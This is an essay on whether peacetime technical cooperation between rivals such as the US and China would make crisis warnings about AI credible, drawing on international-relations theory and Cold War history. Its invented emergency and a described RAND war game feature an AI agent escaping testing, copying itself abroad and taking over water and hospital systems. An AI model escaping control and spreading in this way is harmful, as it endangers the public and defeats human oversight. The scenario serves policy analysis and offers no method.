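# Routine technical cooperation on AI between rival states as preparation for a crisis

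## What is the claim that routine technical cooperation prepares rivals for a crisis?

Routine technical cooperation is regular joint work on a practical problem by specialists from different states when there is no emergency. Rivals have often cooperated in this way. American and Soviet specialists worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War, and the American and Russian space agencies became partners in the International Space Station. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites both cases in asking what rivals could do together on artificial intelligence (AI).

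Some scholars and diplomats want the United States and China to jointly test AI models, write standards and exchange scientists, partly because they think this would help in an emergency. People who have worked together know whom to call and use terms in the same way, so a warning from one side is more likely to convince the other. This claim is more modest than functionalism, the theory that states which cooperate on practical tasks gradually become less likely to fight, because it doesn't depend on the rivalry easing.

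### An invented emergency

Suppose a company in State A is testing how well an AI agent, a system that carries out long computer tasks by itself, can find security holes. At two in the morning the agent escapes its test environment and starts copying itself to machines abroad. By four it has reached the control systems of several water companies and two hospitals in State B, A's main rival. B's security teams trace the traffic to servers in A. B's ministers meet at six and want to know by noon whether this is an accident or an attack.

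At seven, an official in state A telephones state B to say that a model escaped during a test, that nobody ordered this, and that there is a way to block it. All of this is true, but A would say the same thing if it had launched an attack and wanted B not to respond until the afternoon.

Whoever takes the call in B has to know who is calling, and whether the caller has seen the evidence or is reading out a statement. The caller also has to understand the system. A duty officer at a foreign ministry probably can't say whether the agent needs to contact a server to keep running, and B's engineers need that answer before they decide what to disconnect. Both sides have to mean the same thing by the same words. If the caller says the agent is "contained", that might mean it can no longer spread, or that it has stopped running everywhere. An engineer who assumes the second meaning when the caller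 intended the first will switch the pumps back on too early. Finally, B needs something it can check for itself, such as a sample of the agent's files or a prediction of which machines it will try next.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game at RAND, an American research organisation, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players who suspected China regarded it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If a runaway AI agent was responsible, players wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. In the second half they learned that a set of uncontrolled AI agents was responsible,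 and they said it would have helped to build a private channel to China on such risks beforehand. This was the view of Americans in a two-hour game, and it isn't evidence that such a channel would work. But the game does show that a believable phone call between the two governments would be valuable, because the players' response depended on who was responsible.

### Two meanings of trust

At seven in the morning, B needs crisis-time trust, which is the willingness in an emergency to believe a message from the other side and act on it before it can be fully checked. Scholars of international relations often use "trust" more broadly. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, whose definition Wheeler (2008) quotes and criticises, treats it as a belief that the other side would rather cooperate than exploit one's own cooperation.

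Suppose that before A calls, B's officials think there is one chance in four that the event is an accident, which makes the odds 1 to 3. That figure reflects their view of A's intentions. The call then multiplies the odds by a ratio: how likely A would be to send this exact message after an accident, divided by how likely A would be to send it during an attack. If A would be just as likely to send it during an attack, the ratio is 1 and the call changes nothing. Now suppose the message includes technical details that A would give in 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, because they would help B defend itself. The ratio is 9, the odds become 9 to 3, and B should put the chance of an accident at 75%, without having had to think well of A beforehand.

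Peacetime contact could in principle improve either number. The crisis argument depends mostly on the ratio, because a caller is harder to fake when they have a reputation to lose, use terms both sides understand, and give details that B's engineers can test.

But if B starts the day with odds of 1 to 99 on an accident, the same call raises B's estimate of that chance only to about 8%. Deep distrust may also keep officials from weighing the message. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* describes how such distrust leads policy-makers to dismiss cooperative signals, and recommends a series of small agreements that let each side test the other's good faith at little risk. An honest caller may also pass on a lie without knowing it. This worry already exists in calm times. In the China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*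 (2026), Yaqi Li notes that Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the state's.

### The forms that contact takes

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, such as the US–China government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives the example of a US–China dialogue on nuclear issues that two research organisations ran in turn from 2004 to 2019. Track 2 talks involve only private experts. The talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began this way before officials took over.

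The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes that people often call Tracks 1.5 and 2 "back channel" diplomacy. The term is more useful if it means only a private route for messages between governments, outside their normal diplomatic contacts. The standard example is Robert Kennedy's private meetings with the Soviet ambassador during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A Track 2 group can serve as a back channel only if one of its members can reach a minister.

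The work itself also varies. In joint testing, teams from different states evaluate the same AI models using agreed methods, as the American and British AI safety institutes have done. Those two countries are allies, so their example shows only what joint testing looks like. Shared standards work means drafting common definitions and procedures. Countries have written cryptographic standards together through the International Organization for Standardization while each kept its own secure systems. Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar work on a common definition of an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, whether by accident, misuse or loss of control. Scientist exchanges range from short visits to years in a foreign laboratory. In one modest example, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules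 for advanced models at a March 2026 workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai.

Joint declarations differ from technical cooperation because signing one does not put engineers in contact with each other. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on AI in Seoul in 2024. Bucknall and colleagues class it as coordination, in which the parties acknowledge shared views, rather than collaboration, in which they do something together.

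### The four links

To get from a workshop in a calm year to a decision in a bad week, four things have to happen.

| Link | What would count as evidence | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contact creates ties and shared terms | Named people who can reach each other directly; definitions that both sides use in their own work | A count of meetings, or a friendly communiqué |
| 2. These survive political strain | The same people still in touch after sanctions, a military incident or a change of government | Ties that lasted through years when nothing strained them |
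| 3. Someone uses them in an emergency and is believed | A dated message, and a recipient who relied on it before checking it | A line that existed, or that carried only test calls |
| 4. The government acts | Records or testimony from decision-makers showing that the message changed what they did | An expert's own recollection of having been influential |

Each of the four links depends on the one before it, so the whole chain is less likely to hold than any one link. If each had a 70% chance of holding once the previous one had held, all four would hold about 24% of the time. A channel that works one time in four may still be well worth having when the alternative is an accidental war. But a strong case for the first link gives little reason to think the fourth would hold.

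The first link has the best support. In RAND's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye examined unofficial security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. About 750 people, some 200 of them from the military, took part in the Middle Eastern dialogues during the 1990s. A core group of participants came away with a common vocabulary, and senior Iranian advisers even used it when giving talks. Some participants, though, ended up thinking worse of their adversary. In *Track 2 Dialogues* (2023), Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar reviewed research on dialogue between groups in conflict and found that trust and empathy usually rise among those who attend. Some evidence suggests that these gains reverse after people go home, especially if the conflict continues, which counts against the second link.

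The evidence is weaker for the later steps of the claim. Fisher and colleagues report that research on whether ideas from dialogues reach policy rests mostly on single case studies. Kaye gives examples, including an agreement between India and Pakistan to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, which unofficial groups had discussed before the governments took it up. But those governments had years to consider the idea, while State B has only until noon.

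### Who makes the claim

RAND's January 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* makes this argument under the heading "Cooperation Later Might Depend on Engagement Now". RAND argues that American specialists should meet Chinese ones now to build relationships, knowledge of their counterparts and some degree of trust, because AI may later cause emergencies that require cooperation. Its historical example is permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and RAND credits earlier contact between the two sides as an important reason why this succeeded. A lack of similar contact with China and Pakistan impeded sharing even where circumstances otherwise favoured it.

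The RAND commentary makes the claim cautiously, with "might" in its heading. It favors topics such as risk management and incident reporting over technical work, because methods for making AI safer often make it more capable too. Engagement on those topics would produce acquaintances and perhaps shared terms, but it is less clear that the people calling each other in a crisis would understand the other side's systems. The nuclear locks are an example of a planned transfer of technology, so they offer some evidence on whether contact makes later cooperation easier, but hardly any on whether anyone would believe a warning in a crisis.

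Xiao Qian, the deputy head of an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a scenario closer to the invented emergency. Xiao wrote *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) in September, as the two governments prepared to resume official talks on AI. Xiao warns that one side could mistake a technical failure in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack, with little time or information to tell the difference, and retaliate. Xiao proposes emergency contact points between the relevant agencies, a joint technical group that meets regularly, and protected venues where scientists can disagree openly. Xiao also identifies an "expertise-authority gap": the people who understand advanced AI are in companies and universities, while governments hold the power to manage a crisis. This gap falls between the third link and the fourth.

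Yet Xiao concedes that the main obstacles to cooperation are "less technical than political", and that progress in official talks will probably require at least some mutual confidence and a favourable political climate. Critics of the whole idea start their case from these same points.

### The opposing view

The opposing view is that political relations determine whether technical ties exist, rather than the other way around, so ties that flourished when nobody needed them disappear in a crisis. Even Kaye, who is broadly sympathetic to unofficial dialogue, acknowledges that such channels may be hardest to set up when they are most needed.

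The record of US–China crisis calls gives considerable support to the view that routine contact does not carry over into a crisis. In February 2023, within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach the Chinese defence minister on a special crisis line that had been in routine use for years. The minister declined the call. China's defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere", according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). David Sedney, who had negotiated the arrangement for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings, but that when the subject was sensitive they promised to check with their leaders and nothing happened.

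*A Crisis in Communication* (Chen, 2023) lists earlier failures in 1999, 2001 and August 2022 and gives the usual explanations. Chinese officials have little freedom to talk without approval from above. Their leaders may regard such talks as an endorsement of American military activity near China, and may think they would lose the initiative by answering, particularly if they blame Washington for the crisis. None of these problems arises because officials do not know each other, so closer acquaintance would not obviously fix them.

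Regular talks have also ended because one government chose to end them. In July 2024 China halted consultations on nuclear arms control, saying that American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the political atmosphere (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, points to the disappointing results of earlier talks as another possible reason.

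There is a subtler version of the objection, in which shared interests do all the work. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring even strategic rivals to the table. Greminger means this as encouragement. But if it is right, rivals will cooperate once the danger is plain to both, and the years of workshops add speed at most. (In the invented emergency, admittedly, speed is what everyone is short of.)

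Defenders can point to a call that China did answer. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that the US government was stable and would not attack China. They talked for over an hour. Chen thinks Li took the call largely because Beijing was unsure what was happening in American politics. State B is similarly unsure what is happening and eager for information. But it also blames the caller's country for the crisis, and Beijing has tended not to answer calls in that situation.

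Defenders can also point to ties that have survived political conflict. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of Track 2 talks on AI since October 2019, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US administration. Writing for China Focus, Li attributes this partly to private funding, which neither government could withdraw, but complains that such work rarely reaches policymakers. The two are probably connected, because governments have little reason to interfere with a dialogue they neither fund nor depend on, but its members may then have no official to call when the water companies' systems fail. Official channels give direct access to people with authority, but those people can quickly close them. A convincing case for the claim would therefore need ties that reached people able to act in a crisis and that lasted between governments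 hostile enough to have strong reasons to cut them.

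## Why would working together make rivals trust each other?

In 1943 the political theorist David Mitrany published *A Working Peace System*, a plan for avoiding another world war. Mitrany doubted that governments would ever hand their sovereignty to a world federation, but thought they might let international agencies handle particular tasks. One agency might run a continent's railways, and another might regulate aviation worldwide. People who relied on these agencies would shift some of their loyalty from their own states to the agencies. The agencies would multiply, and war would become less likely because it would wreck services that everyone used.

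This original form of functionalism assumes that governments won't sabotage the agencies, but rival governments might. Functionalists also tend to trace wars to practical problems such as poverty. If two states are quarrelling over who owns an island, cooperating on malaria doesn't address the cause.

### Spillover and its limits

The American political scientist Ernst Haas turned Mitrany's idea into a theory that scholars could test, which became known as neofunctionalism. His book *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France, West Germany and four other countries had put their coal and steel industries under common rules. Haas argued that cooperation in one field creates pressure to cooperate in the next, an effect called spillover. For example, a common market in coal works badly if each country's railways charge more to carry foreign coal,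 so governments that want the benefits of the first agreement have a reason to make a second one about railways. Haas also expected companies and trade unions to start lobbying the new European institutions instead of their own governments, and the institutions to push for more powers.

In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, began a months-long boycott of the European institutions. Neofunctionalists admitted that "de Gaulle has proved us wrong". Integration stayed slow through the 1970s, and in 1975 Haas published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. He took back that verdict late in his career, after integration had picked up again. But by then critics such as Stanley Hoffmann and Andrew Moravcsik had built a competing theory, in which governments decide how fast integration goes and can stop it when they like.

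Rivals are a harder case for spillover than France and its neighbours, which were allies. Haas thought spillover depended on background conditions, including a pluralistic society, where companies and unions can organise independently and press for what they want. The Soviet Union didn't have one. And since one leader could halt the process even among allies, it would be unwise to count on it between rivals. The argument about crises doesn't need spillover, because it doesn't depend on the rivalry easing.

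### Experts who come to share ideas

Cooperation might also change what experts believe. Peter Haas, Ernst's son, edited a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization* on epistemic communities, which are networks of experts whom governments consult on a subject. Members of such a community have four things in common:

- values, which give them a reason to care about the problem
- beliefs about what causes it
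- tests for deciding whether a claim about it is true
- a policy that they want governments to adopt

In the same issue, Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) applied the concept to nuclear arms control. The community was American and included physicists, economists who used game theory, and analysts at RAND. It worked out most of its ideas around 1960. One was that defending your own cities could make war more likely, because a rival that fears losing the ability to strike back may fire early in a crisis. Most American generals found this odd, since it seemed to imply that the United States should leave its cities undefended and perhaps not even aim at Soviet missiles.

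Adler argues that the American government adopted these ideas as its basis for negotiation, that they spread to Soviet experts, and that they ended up in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Soviet and American specialists had places to discuss them, including a joint study group on disarmament that began meeting in 1965 and continued for ten years. In the early 1960s, RAND analysts thought that Soviet military planners had no interest in the American approach, but a decade later Soviet officials were saying some of the same things as the Americans.

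It is hard to say how much of this came from contact. One observer whom Adler cites noticed the Soviet change after the Cuban missile crisis, which had given both sides a good reason to think again. A Soviet analyst could also have learned the theory from print, without meeting an American. The American journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control in 1960, and a revised edition sold out a printing of 20,000 copies. Adler adds that Soviet leaders wanted a treaty partly because they thought the Americans were well ahead in technology, and because they hoped to save money and have their equal status recognised.

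Even so, Adler's account gives some support to the first link, that contact creates ties and shared terms. It also suggests that experts don't have to agree on everything, because the American community was a coalition of factions that disagreed about a good deal. In a crisis, some of Peter Haas's criteria matter more than others. State B's engineers can work with a caller who has different values and wants different policies, provided that both understand how the escaped agent spreads and what would count as proof that it has stopped. But the American ideas took more than a decade to get from seminars to a treaty, so their history offers little evidence about whether a government would believe a warning within hours.

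### Do shared organisations reduce conflict?

If functionalism is right, states that belong to more of the same international organisations should fight less. Researchers usually test this by counting the militarised disputes (threats, displays or uses of force) between each pair of states each year. They then check whether pairs with more shared memberships have fewer disputes, after allowing for factors such as distance, trade and military power.

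Some studies find that shared membership in international organisations reduces disputes between states, while others find no effect or an increase. The findings conflict partly because states don't join these organisations at random. Friendly states join the same ones because they are friendly, which makes the organisations look better at preventing disputes than they are. But neighbours with a lot of business to settle also share many memberships, and they have more to fight about, which biases the results the other way.

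In 2004, Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom suggested in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* that earlier researchers had gone wrong by counting every organisation equally, whether it shared weather data or could send mediators. When Boehmer and colleagues separated organisations by purpose and structure, they found that only those with a security mandate and well-developed institutions were likely to reduce disputes. A committee that meets twice a year to agree on technical definitions would not be in that group.

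The length of disputes may be a better guide to crises than their number, because it concerns what happens after a dispute starts. Between 1950 and 2000, militarised disputes ended sooner when the two states belonged to more of the same organisations, even after researchers accounted for some pairs being more likely to get into disputes. The effect came from organisations designed to help states keep their promises, while those that could only provide information made no difference to how long disputes lasted. This counts against the argument that technical cooperation helps in a crisis, since technical contact mostly offers information. The evidence isn't decisive, because it covers formal organisations rather than engineers who know each other, and it would miss a phone call that stopped a dispute before it began.

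Technical cooperation can also do harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps its member states with the peaceful use of nuclear technology, partly as a reward for not building weapons. In 2014 the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow compared states that had received different kinds of this help, and found that those helped with the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes for making and handling reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The help may have made weapons easier to build, especially where it passed on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up mainly by working together. Or states that already wanted weapons may have asked for that kind of help. In that case, some governments were using peaceful cooperation as cover, and their willingness to take part was no sign of good intentions.

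### What contact does to individuals

There is much more evidence about whether working together builds trust between people than between states. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice, particularly when the groups meet as equals, work towards a shared goal together and have the support of the authorities. Joint technical work meets most of these conditions, although support from the authorities tends to be intermittent between rivals.

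In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined the results of 515 studies of contact between groups. People who had more contact with another group were usually less prejudiced against it. The link was consistent but small, with an average correlation of about −0.21, which means contact accounted for about 4% of the differences in prejudice between people. Many of these studies were surveys, however, and tolerant people may seek out more contact.

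In 2019, Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green applied a stricter test, keeping only the 27 studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the result at least a day later. On average, contact still reduced prejudice, but the effect was substantially weaker for racial or ethnic prejudice, and none of the studies tested whether contact reduces that kind of prejudice among adults. Middle-aged officials and engineers from rival states also differ greatly from the people in these experiments.

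Results for individuals also may not carry over to governments. The engineers who attend a workshop don't usually decide how their country responds to an attack, and the officials who do may have changed jobs since the last meeting. More importantly, the distrust between states may not come from prejudice. State B's ministers could like and respect everyone they have met from State A and still suspect an attack, because A would gain from one. A scientist in B might be sure that an old colleague in A is honest but believe that A's generals would tell that colleague nothing.

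### What cooperation reveals about intentions

Rival governments could learn something about each other from the fact that they cooperate, depending on what they give up to do so. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), argues that states can reassure each other through costly signals, which are actions that a trustworthy state would be more willing to take than an untrustworthy one. A step that is equally hard for both kinds of state doesn't show which kind is taking it, however hard it is.

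Suppose you believe there is a 30% chance that your rival is trustworthy. You invite it to a cheap exchange, such as an annual workshop. Trustworthy states accept such invitations 90% of the time, and untrustworthy ones 80% of the time, since a workshop costs them little and they might learn something. Your rival accepts. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is trustworthy is now

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83, or about 33%.

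Now suppose that you ask for something costly instead, such as letting your inspectors into a sensitive site. Trustworthy states agree 60% of the time, and untrustworthy ones only 10%, because they have more to hide. If your rival agrees, the chance becomes

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25, or 72%.

With these numbers, sixteen easy exchanges would raise your belief slightly more than the one step that required a real sacrifice, but only if each exchange were fresh evidence. Later exchanges usually aren't, because a government that came to the first workshop for the free information will come to the second for the same reason. But if your rival turned down even an easy exchange, your belief would fall from 30% to about 18%. Cancelling a long-running exchange may therefore do a lot of damage to trust, even if the exchange did little to build it.

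The difference between 33% and 72% can decide whether cooperation happens at all. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a version of Kydd's model in which each state chooses whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what kind of state it faces. These are the payoffs:

| | The rival cooperates | The rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy state cooperates | 2 | −1 |
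| Trustworthy state defects | 1 | 0 |
| Hostile state cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Hostile state defects | 2 | 0 |

A hostile state does better by defecting whatever the other side does. A trustworthy state prefers to cooperate, but only with a partner that cooperates too. If it believes with probability *t* that its rival is trustworthy and will cooperate, then cooperating gives it 2*t* − (1 − *t*) on average and defecting gives it *t*, so cooperating is better when *t* is above one half. The value of *t* is still well below one half after the workshop but rises above it after the inspection.

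Kydd's model has two rounds, and states can use the first to signal that they are trustworthy before the second, where more is at stake. If the first round matters too little, a hostile state will cooperate in it so that it can cheat later for more. If it matters too much, a trustworthy state won't risk cooperating. Kydd finds that there is always a level of stakes in between at which a trustworthy state will cooperate and a hostile one won't, however little the two sides trust each other at the start.

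The payoffs above determine where that middle range lies. If α is the ratio of the first round's stakes to the second's, a hostile state prefers to cheat immediately when α is above 2*t*, and a trustworthy state will risk cooperating as long as α is below 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*). If *t* is 30%, α has to be between 0.6 and 1.5. The first step must therefore be worth at least 60% of what is at stake later, and a workshop is worth far less than that if the later stakes are war and peace. If *t* is 10%, smaller steps are enough, but α has to be between 0.20 and 0.25. A range still exists, as Kydd says, but governments that can only guess at each other's payoffs would have trouble choosing a first step that falls within it.

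When Yoder and Haynes had participants play the game in a laboratory, they were also more suspicious than the model predicts. Trustworthy players recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were moderate, as Kydd expected. But even the most credible signals left players quite uncertain, and pairs of trustworthy players often failed to cooperate. Low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder, whereas in Kydd's theory two trustworthy states can overcome it. The players couldn't talk to each other, so the experiment tested only what people learn from each other's actions.

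A government that is afraid to cooperate first can sometimes show good intentions through its domestic policies, where what it stands to lose depends less on how its rival responds. From 1985 to 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and made it easier for persecuted Jews to emigrate. These steps increased Western trust in Soviet intentions, although they involved no technical cooperation.

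### What cheap exchanges can still provide

Supporters of routine cooperation can accept all of this and reply that workshops are meant to let people meet and agree on terms, not to prove anyone's good intentions. Both are useful whatever each side thinks of the other. You can learn that a rival's engineers use "contained" to mean "no longer spreading", and get the phone number of the person who runs their testing, while remaining convinced that their government is hostile.

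I think this reply is right, in the sense that it identifies what cheap exchanges are good for.

It also fits the invented emergency, where technical details in the call raised B's estimate of the chance of an accident from 25% to 75%. B could use those details only because its engineers understood what A's engineers were saying. Peacetime meetings can build that understanding without changing B's opinion of A.

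But a hostile state attends the same meetings and learns which details B finds convincing, so the shared terms that make an honest warning easier to understand also make a false one easier to write. Suppose an attacker who knows this would include those details in 45% of attacks, half as often as an honest caller would after an accident. The message then only doubles the odds of an accident, to 2 to 3, and B should put the chance of an accident at 40% instead of 75%.

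Even a liar who knows the vocabulary would lose something by revealing certain details. If A tells B which machines the agent will try next, B can disconnect them. An attacker who told the truth about this would lose its targets, and one who lied would be found out as soon as the agent turned up somewhere else. Such a message is itself a costly signal, sent during the crisis rather than before it, and engineers who already share terms can send and check it much faster than strangers could.

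## Did scientists' contacts help in Cold War crises?

American and Soviet scientists began meeting regularly a few years before the most dangerous crises of the Cold War, so the argument can be tested against what happened. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village, to discuss nuclear weapons. They kept meeting elsewhere as the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and about 430 scientists had attended by 1967, according to Kraft and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020). The organisers invited them as private individuals, often on the recommendation of earlier guests, and usually kept journalists out. The Dartmouth Conferences, which began in 1960 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, drew prominent citizens more than scientists. The Ford Foundation paid for the first meeting, and the American group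 there included the diplomat George Kennan and the economist Walt Rostow, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *US-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960).

Both series were Track 2 talks, but many participants were close to their governments. Joseph Rotblat, Pugwash's first secretary-general, recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that the Soviet Academy of Sciences sent its best people, who had influence with Soviet decision-makers. Western organisers also looked for scientists with official connections. The Dartmouth meetings were the idea of Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who campaigned against nuclear weapons. He proposed them in Moscow in 1959 with President Eisenhower's blessing, according to *Six Decades of US-Russia Citizen Dialogue*.

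Rotblat told a story about how well participants could come to understand each other. In 1960 Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat thought the congress was propaganda and talked the committee out of going. Afterwards Topchiev thanked him warmly in private, because he knew that Pugwash would be useless as a channel if the West stopped taking it seriously. The first of the four links requires ties like this one.

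### The week of the missile crisis

On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba and that the United States would blockade further shipments. Soviet and American delegates had just arrived in Andover, Massachusetts, for a Dartmouth Conference. In a 1986 interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, Cousins said that the Americans offered to put their guests on the next plane home, and that the Soviets said they would carry on if the Americans would.

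By Cousins's account, the meeting then became "something of a minor clearing house" between the two sides. Pope John XXIII asked the group to find out whether both governments would welcome a papal appeal for the Soviet Union to withdraw its ships and the United States to lift the blockade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would withdraw the ships. Kennedy thanked the Pope but replied that the problem was the missiles, and the United States would have to "knock them down" if they were still there at six o'clock on Saturday.

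If this account is accurate, the group reached both leaders within days and got answers. But the Pope's proposal didn't deal with the missiles, so accepting it would have left the main dispute unsettled. Cousins also got dates wrong. He placed Kennedy's speech on a Sunday, and he remembered hearing on the radio, shortly before the Saturday deadline, that Khrushchev had agreed to dismantle the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on Sunday 28 October, after that deadline would have passed.

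Pugwash's part in the crisis is less clear. In a 1972 history of the movement, Rotblat wrote that he had called an emergency meeting of influential American and Soviet scientists and spent several days almost continuously on the telephone with Washington and Moscow. The highest authorities in both countries quickly approved the meeting, planned for London within days, but the crisis ended first. Pugwash History's *Pugwash Role in Cuban Missile Crisis* (2009) also reports a bolder claim that the Financial Times printed in 1989. In that version, American scientists used British colleagues in Pugwash to convey an offer that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey if the Soviet Union removed its own from Cuba.

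Those were roughly the terms that ended the crisis. But Rotblat, who made the telephone calls and had good reason to publicize a success, didn't claim one. His silence isn't conclusive, because in 1972 the US government had still not admitted to a deal over Turkey. British Pugwash (2025) maintains that American and Russian Pugwash scientists were an unofficial channel between their governments that week, but doesn't identify any message that went through it.

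Bertrand Russell, the philosopher whose 1955 manifesto with Einstein had led to Pugwash, got a more visible response. He sent telegrams to Kennedy and Khrushchev, and within 48 hours the Soviet news agency began broadcasting Khrushchev's reply, as Seckel describes in *Russell and the Cuban missile crisis*. Khrushchev was replying to a famous man, and the exchange didn't depend on years of contact between specialists.

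### Two or three inspections

After the crisis both leaders wanted a treaty banning nuclear tests. Instruments could detect underground explosions but couldn't always tell them from earthquakes, so Washington wanted the right to inspect a certain number of suspicious sites on Soviet territory each year. Moscow feared that the inspectors would be spies.

The Americans had set their number of inspections at one for every five unidentified seismic events. Soviet scientists thought their country had no more than 60 such events a year, which meant 12 inspections, while American estimates meant up to 20. By November 1962, better detection let the American negotiator Arthur Dean come down to between eight and ten. On 19 December Khrushchev offered two or three. He believed Dean had already told Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, that the United States might accept between two and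 four.

Dean denied it. In a letter sent as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), he said that Kuznetsov had asked in late October whether two or three inspections would be enough, and that he had replied "emphatically no". He said he had also explained that three was too few because the Americans could never let themselves be left with none, so three inspections a year would in practice mean one. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, gave a slightly different account in *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*, saying that Dean had spoken in October only of "a small number". On 7 November Dean gave the number as eight to ten, and a Soviet diplomat then checked the figure with Dean's American colleague.

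The lower figure may have come from scientists instead. Georgy Zhukov, a Soviet official, told Cousins that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had said two or three inspections would be enough. Secretary of State Dean Rusk recorded this after Cousins visited him, in a note that the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published. Carl Kaysen, then a White House aide, heard similar stories about Wiesner and about George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser. Kistiakowsky had talked to a Soviet scientist at a private meeting, perhaps a Pugwash one. Kaysen stressed to WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he knew this only at second hand.

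If these accounts are right, the official American negotiator told Moscow that Washington wanted eight to ten on-site inspections, while the president's own science adviser mentioned two or three. A Soviet leader could reasonably have taken the first figure as an opening bid and the second as what Washington would accept. People expect private talks to be franker than negotiations, so they may give a loose remark more weight than it deserves.

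Khrushchev certainly misread one Pugwash statement. American and Soviet scientists had signed it at the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, and it concerned "black boxes", automatic seismic stations that might reduce the need for inspectors. Khrushchev took it for a British proposal that the United States had accepted. In his reply, published in January 1963 as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy wrote that the American signatories had spoken only for themselves, that they hadn't discussed the matter with responsible officials, and that none of them was a seismologist.

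The misunderstanding about numbers damaged the negotiations. Khrushchev had already persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three inspections, and he felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. Zhukov told Cousins that Soviet leaders thought the Americans had "hoodwinked" them. The two sides met repeatedly in January 1963, and the Americans lowered their demand to seven, but they couldn't agree on a number. In April, newspapers reported a Western proposal for what they believed was 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year. By then Khrushchev was hinting that he might withdraw even his offer of two or three, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

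The scientists weren't solely to blame for this. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in January that he considered inspection unnecessary and was offering a few only to reach an agreement, which left him little room to go higher. He might never have made the offer if he had known what Washington wanted. But once he thought the Americans had tricked him, he was less willing to bargain, just as they were approaching his figure.

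Cousins helped repair the damage. After Andover, the Pope asked him to seek the release of Josyf Slipyj, a Ukrainian archbishop whom the Soviet authorities had held since the 1940s. Cousins saw Kennedy in November and Khrushchev in December, and Khrushchev later freed Slipyj. Cousins thought the Vatican had chosen him because the Dartmouth meetings gave him access and because he had carried messages for the Pope during the crisis.

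In April 1963, with Kennedy's encouragement, Cousins went back to see Khrushchev about the test ban. According to Lawrence Wittner's *Looking Back*, they talked for six hours, and Khrushchev came to accept that the dispute over inspections was "an honest misunderstanding". Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech, which Kennedy gave at American University in June. Wittner gives Cousins much of the credit for that speech, though Kaysen, who contributed to it, thought the initiative came from Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. In July the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground.

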